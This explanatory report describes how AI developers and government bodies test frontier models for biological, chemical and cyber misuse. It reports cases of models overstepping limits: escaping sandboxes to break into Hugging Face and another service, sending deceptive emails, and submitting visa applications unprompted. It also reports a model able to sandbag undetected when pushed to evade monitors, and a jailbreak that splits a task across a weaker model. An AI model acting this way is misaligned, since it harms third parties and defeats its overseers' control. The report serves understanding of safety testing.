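# How AI developers test their own models for catastrophic misuse under voluntary agreements with governments

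## The organisations, the risks and the tests involved

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Under voluntary agreements in the United States and the United Kingdom, several of these companies also share their results with a government body or let its staff test the model, often before public release. In May 2026, when the number of companies with an American agreement rose from two to five, The Next Web called the arrangement the closest thing the United States had to an AI oversight system, although it had no basis in statute and the companies could withdraw at any time.

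### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. One example is the model behind the best chatbot that a subscriber can buy this month, which can draft a letter, find the fault in a program and explain a blood test. A model can stop being a frontier model within a year because better ones have appeared.

*Catastrophic misuse* is people's deliberate use of a model to cause mass casualties or very large damage, chiefly through biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. An example would be someone following a chatbot's instructions to grow a lethal virus, then releasing the virus in a railway station. Using the same chatbot to write fraudulent emails is also misuse, but on a scale that the tests described here do not address.

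A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, regardless of what it would refuse to do in normal use. Many capability evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that testers give to many models to compare their scores. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a benchmark called DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing body. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be useful to either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the questions right. The best got about 67%.

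Those scores measure accuracy. Testers who worry about misuse care more about *uplift*, the help that a person gets from a model beyond what he already knows. A high score does not settle that, since a determined novice might have found the same answers in a textbook. Methods for measuring uplift were still under discussion in late 2026. On 24 November the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, asked for public comments on draft guidance, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI.)

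*Safeguards* are measures that stop users from obtaining dangerous help, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Their strength can vary independently of the model's ability to give such help. On DualChem, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases, and Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that refusals did not rise and fall with the balance of risk and benefit as the researchers had expected. A model that refuses every alarming question may still know the answers. For that reason, developers frequently give the US testing body versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

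In a *self-assessment*, a developer searches its own model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, then judges the risk from what it finds. A carmaker does something similar when it crash-tests its own prototypes and then decides whether the car is safe enough to sell. The judgement matters as much as the testing, because two teams could disagree about what the same scores mean.

### Misuse and misalignment

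Catastrophic misuse starts with a person who intends harm. *Misalignment* is a fault in the model that makes it act against its developer's intentions, even if no user has asked it to. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as separate sources of harm.

In an October 2026 example of an unintended action, a model under test at the AI company Anthropic submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The incident prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI. In the same week, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force had told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models.

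Misuse and misalignment call for different tests. To study misuse, testers play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. To study misalignment, they give the model an ordinary job and watch whether it oversteps its instructions or hides what it has done. Doing well on one kind of test is only weak evidence that a model will do well on the other. For example, a model that always obeyed its user would never do anything it hadn't been asked to do, but without safeguards it would also help a user who wanted to poison someone.

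The abilities involved in misuse and misalignment overlap. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that The Next Web said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Either a criminal or a model that had escaped its developer's control could use that skill. But much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies in 2026 concerned misalignment, and an independent review of that subject may have no bearing on whether the same model would help someone make a nerve agent.

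### Developers, government bodies and independent evaluators

Five companies had agreements with the US testing body in May 2026: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and Mythos; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which develops Gemini; Microsoft, which is best known for its software but also builds AI models; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, which makes Grok. Meta, which owns Facebook and also develops AI models, and Nvidia, which designs the chips that much of the industry depends on, have made safety promises to the White House.

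The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. CAISI has fewer than 200 staff, according to The Next Web. Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

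Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK government's technology department. The two have worked together since their early days. A timeline by the EA Crux Project dates their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to November 2024.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Models that can hack are relevant to both jobs, and The Next Web reported in May 2026 that the agency was using Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. The NSA's expertise is also relevant to the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which singles out models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. CAISI had no role in that order, and the Commerce Department declined to answer questions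 about this from Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter.

Independent evaluators belong to neither a developer nor a government. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks unaided and examines companies' claims about misalignment. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive their users. SecureBio, an American non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, addresses misuse by building tests of what models know about dangerous biology. Scale AI is harder to classify because it builds tests for both companies and governments, and it developed DualChem under a research agreement with CAISI.

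The voluntary arrangements have included a role for outsiders from early on. In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden White House that their security testing would be "carried out in part by independent experts". *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023), an Associated Press report in Federal Times, noted that the promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

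### Changes of name

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into CAISI, a change that the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as a "pro-innovation, pro-science" reform. The centre kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted, although many had expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up AI. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued in updated form.

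By late October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change followed Trump's statement, reported on 30 September in IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), that he would officially rename artificial intelligence. "Superintelligence" ordinarily means a machine far more capable than any person, but, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) pointed out, the government uses it to mean just AI. The new name gave the centre no new powers. CAISI is the name on the May 2026 agreements and the most convenient one for the whole period since June 2025.

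The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. The American body also went by AISI before June 2025, so in older documents the abbreviation can refer to either institute.

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which explains a discrepancy in accounts of the White House accord on AI safety. Hiscott and Hendrycks list xAI among the six companies that signed it in September 2026. By December, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gave SpaceX in its place. Nobody had joined or left. In between, in October, TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reported that Musk would rename the business again, from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI.

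### Who tests, who sees the result and who decides

Who runs a test, who sees the result and who decides on release are separate questions, but people often treat them as one when they hear that a government has "tested" a model.

Suppose a company named Calder is about to launch a model named Wren. Calder hires a firm of biologists, who spend two weeks trying to get a workable recipe for a pathogen out of Wren. Their full report goes to Calder's safety team and a handful of government officials at CAISI, while customers will see only one paragraph about the test in the launch announcement. The decision to release Wren is Calder's alone. Its chief executive reads the report, takes into account that a rival is launching the following week, and releases Wren with an extra filter.

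Any one of these answers can change without changing the others. If CAISI's own staff had tested Wren, Calder would still have made the decision, because CAISI had no authority to delay or block a release, as The Next Web stressed in May 2026. If Calder had published the biologists' full report, far more people would have seen the result, including some who should not, but the company would still have made the decision. Medicines are handled differently, in that the manufacturer runs the clinical trials, but a regulator reads the data and decides whether the manufacturer may sell the drug.

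A different organisation can also write the test. Scale prepared DualChem, but its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government had to be the one to analyse the report and make the policy decisions. Such a decision might be a warning to hospitals or a new rule for federal purchasing, but it would not by itself keep Wren off the market.

### Main dates

- **21 July 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
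- **29 August 2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic sign agreements that give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.
- **3 June 2025:** The Commerce Department turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which covers models with strong cyber abilities.
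- **29 September 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **3 December 2026:** The six signatories accept deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 for carrying out the accord.

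## How a developer searches its own model for misuse risk

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are written policies for finding catastrophic risks in the companies' own models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that all three mention outside evaluators, but only "as appropriate" or when available. In practice, the developer chooses which attacks to worry about, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. It then publishes an account in a *system card*, a document released with a new model that can run to more than 200 pages.

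### Choosing which attacks to look for

Developers cannot test for every crime, so they start with *threat models*, which describe an attacker, his resources and his aim. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) uses two for chemical and biological weapons. In one, a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, makes and uses a known weapon. In the other, a well-funded team tries to develop a new weapon and lacks only the help of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic tests whether the model can help throughout the process, because one alarming answer still leaves an attacker with many difficult steps.

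If the developer leaves an attack out at this stage, the later tests will probably miss it. The biologists in the Calder example spent two weeks on pathogens, so their report would contain nothing about nerve agents. Anthropic's card has sections on chemical, biological and cyber misuse but none on nuclear weapons. The omission may be sensible, since a nuclear bomb needs material that no chatbot can supply, but readers can't learn from the card how much the model knows about nuclear weapons.

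### Setting the thresholds

A *threshold* is a level of ability at which the developer has promised to act, such as by adding safeguards or restricting access. Developers define their thresholds in words rather than test scores.

| Developer | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2: does the work of the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon. | Tier 1: gives meaningful help with known methods of attack, but depends on people for large operations. Tier 2: runs whole operations by itself, develops new methods and adapts to keep its access. |
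| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without a person. | High: removes existing bottlenecks to attacks on a larger scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. |
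| Google DeepMind | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. |

OpenAI's weapons thresholds and its High level for cyber are from April 2025. Google DeepMind's thresholds are from September 2025, and the wording may differ in the 2026 version of its framework.

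Google DeepMind's definitions refer to expected harm, so the company has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do, as well as what the model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly describe abilities, which are easier to test. For the upper cyber threshold, OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions, while Anthropic's Tier 2 requires several abilities together. A model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, but couldn't run a whole operation alone, would be Critical at OpenAI but might stay in Tier 1 at Anthropic. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, but because the thresholds differ, those ratings alone don't show which model was better at hacking.

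Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages redacted, has a section on an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The policy Anthropic adopted in February had already put less emphasis on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk chapter in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single threshold would exclude, but it is harder for an outsider to prove wrong. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) asked the company to specify what higher number would have triggered CB-2.

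### Bringing out the model's full ability

Testers get past refusals by using a model with reduced safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only". They also try to bring out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools, further training and more computing time, a process called *elicitation*. A low score can come from a weak model or a half-hearted test, and testers can't tell which from the score alone.

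Small changes to a test can raise a model's score. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The model averaged 11.80 out of 16 points when it could stop at any time, and 12.61 when the testing software prompted it to keep trying. In a biological design task, Anthropic gave the model 24 hours instead of two, along with eight graded reports of an older model's attempts, and it did better on every measure. The two-hour scores therefore understated its ability, and an attacker could also let it run for longer than two hours.

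The helpful-only version occasionally refused dangerous biology tasks or did them badly, and Anthropic suspected that its scientific judgement was worse than the final model's. The company thought its conclusions still held, but said it was modestly less confident in them.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of this with Mythos 5.1. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. The monitors' failure to detect sandbagging is therefore weak evidence that there was none, though the experiment doesn't show that Astra would sandbag unprompted.

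### Comparing people with and without the model

To measure uplift, a developer needs to know how well people do without the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early trial by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Of the seven developers the institute examined in July 2025, only Anthropic had listed a trial of this kind.

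Groups of that size can reveal only large effects. With nine people in each group, a standard trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average person with the model outscores about nine in ten of those without it. A smaller benefit could still matter if thousands of people had access to the model, but the trial would probably find no significant difference.

The choice of comparison group can also make a danger look smaller. A control group that has only the internet lets the developer measure all the help the model gives. In a virology trial for the April 2026 card (*Section 2*), people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison measures only the improvement from one model to the next. Several modest improvements can add up to a large one even if no single comparison looks alarming.

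A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. Laboratory work often goes wrong for reasons that aren't written down, so a test based on written plans may overstate how much the model helps. It may also understate the help if the model is better at working out why an experiment failed than at writing the first plan.

### A biological assessment: Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1, like its previous models, as having CB-1 abilities. It then used both human judgement and automated tests to assess whether the model had reached CB-2.

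Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and none of the specialists gave it a 4.

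In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates teamed up with experts in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise tested whether the model could close the gap between generalists and specialists, not how much it helped overall.

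The automated test results looked more worrying. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for notable ability. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.22. Another task involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences and designing new ones. The model's predictions beat the 90th percentile score among 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology.

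Anthropic nevertheless concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2. It relied mainly on the human testers, who found that the model made overoptimistic plans, presented guesses as reliable figures, sometimes misstated the findings of real papers and rarely offered new ideas.

Those faults matter to anyone who needs the model to replace an expert. But Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, and the well-funded team in the CB-2 threat model would probably include such people. The conclusion also depends on few opinions, at least in chemistry, where three experts disagreed about whether the model helped at all.

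A model below the CB-2 threshold can still be dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold too, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November, after new exercises that included a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to passages of the card that Mowshowitz quotes. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but was not convinced that the method would give advance warning of a model that overcame these weaknesses.

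### A cyber assessment of the same model

For its cyber tests, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. It compared the model with two predecessors, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and had no human comparison group.

In one test, each model received 50 categories of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser and had to develop an *exploit*, a program that uses a flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials (98%), Mythos 5 in 221 (88%) and Opus 5 in 131 (52%). Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws in the next version, and the test left out some of the browser's defences, including a barrier that would help contain an attack on a real user.

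Another test gave Mythos 5.1 no hints about where the flaws were. Anthropic took about 830 starting points in 228 open-source software projects and asked the model to find a flaw and exploit it as far as it could. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, about the same as its predecessors, but it reached the highest grade more often. That grade meant taking control of what the program did next, which Mythos 5.1 did on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5.

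Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, adding that the model was getting closer to Tier 2 but that the company had "yet to see novel offensive capability". The tests show that the model has progressed more clearly than they show that it is safely below Tier 2. A score of 98% leaves almost no room to measure a stronger model, and a model that can turn known crashes into exploits may or may not be able to invent a new kind of attack. The card doesn't state what score would have moved the model into Tier 2.

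OpenAI was more willing to act on incomplete evidence. It had rated earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. After new test results and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. By the time it released the model on 3 September, it was saying that Astra met the Critical threshold. A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold will spend money on unnecessary safeguards if it wrongly assumes so, but will leave a dangerous model with too little protection if it wrongly assumes not.

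Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs on the same benchmark, or 54%, but the two companies may have counted different things. Anthropic warned that its figures might not be directly comparable with those on public leaderboards.

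### How cyber tests can cause harm

A cyber test can cause harm more directly than a biological test because the model runs programs, sends data over a network and tries to break into a target. In a biological test the model mostly produces text, and someone would still have to work in a laboratory before anybody fell ill. The target in a cyber test is normally a copy inside a *sandbox*, a sealed computer environment, so no outsider is harmed. If the model reaches the internet, the same actions become a real attack, and the testers have often switched off the safeguards that might have stopped it.

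That happened several times in 2026. Models that OpenAI was testing bypassed restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues use the incident to argue for closer outside scrutiny. Irregular, an outside testing company, set up a test wrongly and accidentally gave Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that the model broke into another company's service and made unauthorised changes. Irregular said that Anthropic had disclosed the same type of mistake the week before.

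Government testers had similar trouble in July, when AISI's cyber tests led to 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These included deceptive emails, Nolan reported, and stemmed from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safety filters, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets. The totals are also weak evidence of which model is more dangerous, because one long episode can produce many actions.

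After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and introduced monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a model's work. AISI began building network controls and real-time monitoring. These precautions can make a test less realistic, because a sealed environment has no defenders who notice and respond to an attack, and it includes only the systems that the testers thought to copy. The developer may underestimate what the model could do outside that environment.

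### Attacking the safeguards

The developer first measures what the model can do without safeguards, then tests the version that the public will use. Testers look for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts or other tricks that get round the safeguards. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1, but with stronger protection. To catch cyber attacks, Anthropic screens all traffic with a detector that examines the model's internal activity. A separate AI model then helps decide whether to block suspicious exchanges.

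Anthropic hired outside firms to attack this system. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got one by splitting the task into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the missing parts. Anthropic expected that weaker models could have achieved comparable results on their own. Still, an attacker can combine several models, so a developer that tests only its own model will miss what the combination can do. Another firm, 10a Labs, tried over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.

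Even if a safeguard withstands every attempt to defeat it in testing, considerable doubt remains about how often it would fail. Suppose that testers make 300 attempts and all fail. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. That makes 1% the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts, a shortcut called the "rule of three", gives the same answer. A chance much higher than 1% would be hard to reconcile with 300 failures, but the test does not show that the chance is 1%.

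If the true chance of success is 1% per attempt, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^500). If the true chance is 0.01% per attempt, that probability falls to about 5%. Three hundred failures are consistent with either figure. To show with 95% confidence that 500 attempts had less than a 1% chance of producing a success, the testers would need about 150,000 failures in a row.

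These calculations assume that the attempts are *independent*, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The testers' attempts may not be independent. If they tried ten ideas and reworded each one 30 times, and the rewording made no difference, they in effect made ten attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 26%.

An attacker's attempts to get past a safeguard may not be independent. If each of 500 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, he would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. But suppose there is a 1% chance that his method works every time, and that otherwise it never works. His 500 attempts then succeed or fail together, and his overall chance is 1%. A real attacker might do better than the independent calculation predicts by learning from each failure, or worse if the company closed his account after the twentieth attempt.

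If the 6,700 prompts from 10a Labs had been independent attempts of the kind real attackers would make, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.045% per attempt. An attacker with 500 attempts would still have up to a 20% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts by reporting how often Astra resists all of *n* attacks, instead of how often it resists the average attack. It ran those tests without the extra filters it uses in its products, so the results measure only one layer of protection.

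### Deciding on release

Someone then has to turn the scores and opinions into a decision. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's approach to its risk categories as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thought the decisions were mostly good. Some judgement is unavoidable, because no formula converts an expert's rating of 2 out of 4 into a number of deaths. But even when a government body has repeated some of the tests, the people making this judgement work for a company that wants to sell the model.

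Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI released Astra on the same day it published the card rating the model Critical. According to Android Central, OpenAI at first limited the model to defensive tasks, such as checking code for security problems, and blocked it from creating exploits. OpenAI planned to let trusted users do more later. Its framework also required safeguards for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, restricted its early use and paused any work that did not comply.

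According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has weaker restrictions in those fields. The safety of this arrangement depends on Fable's safeguards and on how well Anthropic checks Mythos applicants.

Once strong safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to find out exactly how dangerous its model is. Anthropic acknowledges that it may then spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. It applied the safeguards to Mythos 5.1 even though it found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had CB-1 abilities, and it judged the remaining risk low but "still not negligible". Applying the safeguards was cautious, but the ones around the model would no longer help if a thief copied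 it. It would then matter a great deal how far past the threshold the model was.

### Watching for misuse after release

A developer can test only the attacks that its testers think of, so it also watches what customers do. Anthropic screens conversations as they happen, pays people who report ways around its safeguards and gathers intelligence about malicious users. In September 2026, the company announced that it had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). The users included several scientists and state-backed research groups, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026).

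A user's intent is difficult to judge from a question alone. A virologist who asks how a pathogen spreads may be working on a vaccine or a weapon. Developers also can't tell from how many accounts they block how many others they missed. If the number of blocked accounts rises, the cause could be more attackers or better detection.

Developers also change the safeguards after release. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85%, because the model had been turning away too many harmless requests. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company continued to block work with both peaceful and military uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may have helped many biologists without helping any attackers. But only new tests could establish whether the looser filter was as hard to defeat,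 because any attack tests from before August applied to a stricter one.

All of this monitoring requires the developer to run the model on computers it controls. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy and remove the safeguards. The developer can't see what that person asks or cut off their access.

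## Why governments rely on developers' own tests

Governments could refuse to trust any test that they hadn't run themselves. The American and British testing bodies do run their own tests, but they depend on developers for access to the models and for much of the evidence about them. The case for relying on self-assessment has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer knows its model better than anyone else does.
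2. It has the computing power and the specialist staff that testing requires.
3. It can test throughout training, while an outsider arrives late.
4. It has its own reasons to find dangers.
5. Therefore the developer's tests, shared with a government, give more safety for each week of delay than tests by the state alone.

### What the developer knows

A developer has the model's training records, its unfinished versions and the logs of customers' requests. The logs are especially useful for studying misuse. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic tried to work out how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of each attacker's work. An outside tester with only the model could not have done this.

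The developer's conclusions can be hard to check if it withholds the same logs. In a letter about three incidents involving Anthropic's models, the office of U.S. Rep. Casar of Texas complained that "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" one of the company's assurances while it withholds the logs.

A developer can also know its model well but overlook how people are using it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even an attacker with basic technical training.

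Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its own risk report, and a government team testing the public version of the model would probably never have seen the contractors' platforms. Although the lapse is a reason to trust developers less, it doesn't show that an outsider would have known more.

### Nuclear weapons: where the state knows more

The argument that developers are best placed to test their own models is weakest for nuclear weapons, because governments classify much of what a tester would need to know. A company's engineers may be unable to tell whether a model's detailed answer about a warhead is correct, or which detail is dangerous, and an official who told them might reveal classified information.

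The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency's experts worked in a top secret environment, looked for ways to misuse the model and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so the public can't tell how much either model would have helped someone build a nuclear bomb.

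After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the agency kept the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it. The staff used the list to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

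Anthropic also had confidential information to protect, since it didn't want to give its customers' conversations to a security agency. It therefore tested the classifier on artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) based on examples from the NNSA. The NNSA checked whether the classifications were right, and Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

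The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its verdicts were correct. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been about weapons (the 3.8% overall error rate divided by the 5.2% miss rate). In a set of 300, about 220 prompts would have been about weapons and only about 80 harmless. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts is consistent with a true rate of almost 4%, or nearly 40,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

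Some false alarms did appear in real use. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier was already running on a limited share of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025. It wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second step, in which several flagged conversations were reviewed together, showed that they were harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running, but they were using deliberately alarming prompts, whereas a real attacker would try to sound like a student.

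In this case the company knew its model and its users, and the government knew which answers were dangerous, so neither could have built the classifier as well alone. The partnership also depended on good relations between them. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The dispute was about military use of Claude, not the quality of the nuclear tests.

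### Staff and computing power

Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that running a frontier model to test it is cheap compared with training it, which takes enormous computing power. Her paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, comments on an OpenAI proposal of the same name. She thinks that if CAISI had about $100 million a year, the budget implied by a draft House bill, the cost of paying scarce experts and setting up computers for classified work would limit it more than the cost of running models.

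A government can buy both. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for officials to assess directly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concedes that no private company can replicate the federal government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction. Khan sees this as an argument for having the government do the testing.

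Money would not solve the problem quickly, however. Special hiring powers could speed up recruitment but would not close the gap with industry pay. Many people with the right experience have worked for the developers, so a well-staffed government body would have to manage its own conflicts of interest. Thorough elicitation also costs more than a quick benchmark run, especially if it includes further training. Developers have more staff and computing power at present only because governments have not paid to match them.

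### Testing during training

A developer can test a half-trained model and discover a dangerous ability months before launch, early enough to change the training or tighten security. If CAISI first sees Wren two weeks before Calder launches it, CAISI may find the same ability, but Calder will already have promised the model to customers.

Outsiders test models late because developers give them access late. A government could ask for access to unfinished models, and OpenAI has proposed a step towards this. It warns that tests triggered by a release may not show governments enough of how abilities develop, and suggests regular outside assessments that would also cover highly capable models used inside the company.

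Earlier access increases the risk that an unfinished model will be stolen, because more people can reach it. Early test results also go out of date as training continues, so someone would have to repeat the tests on the finished model.

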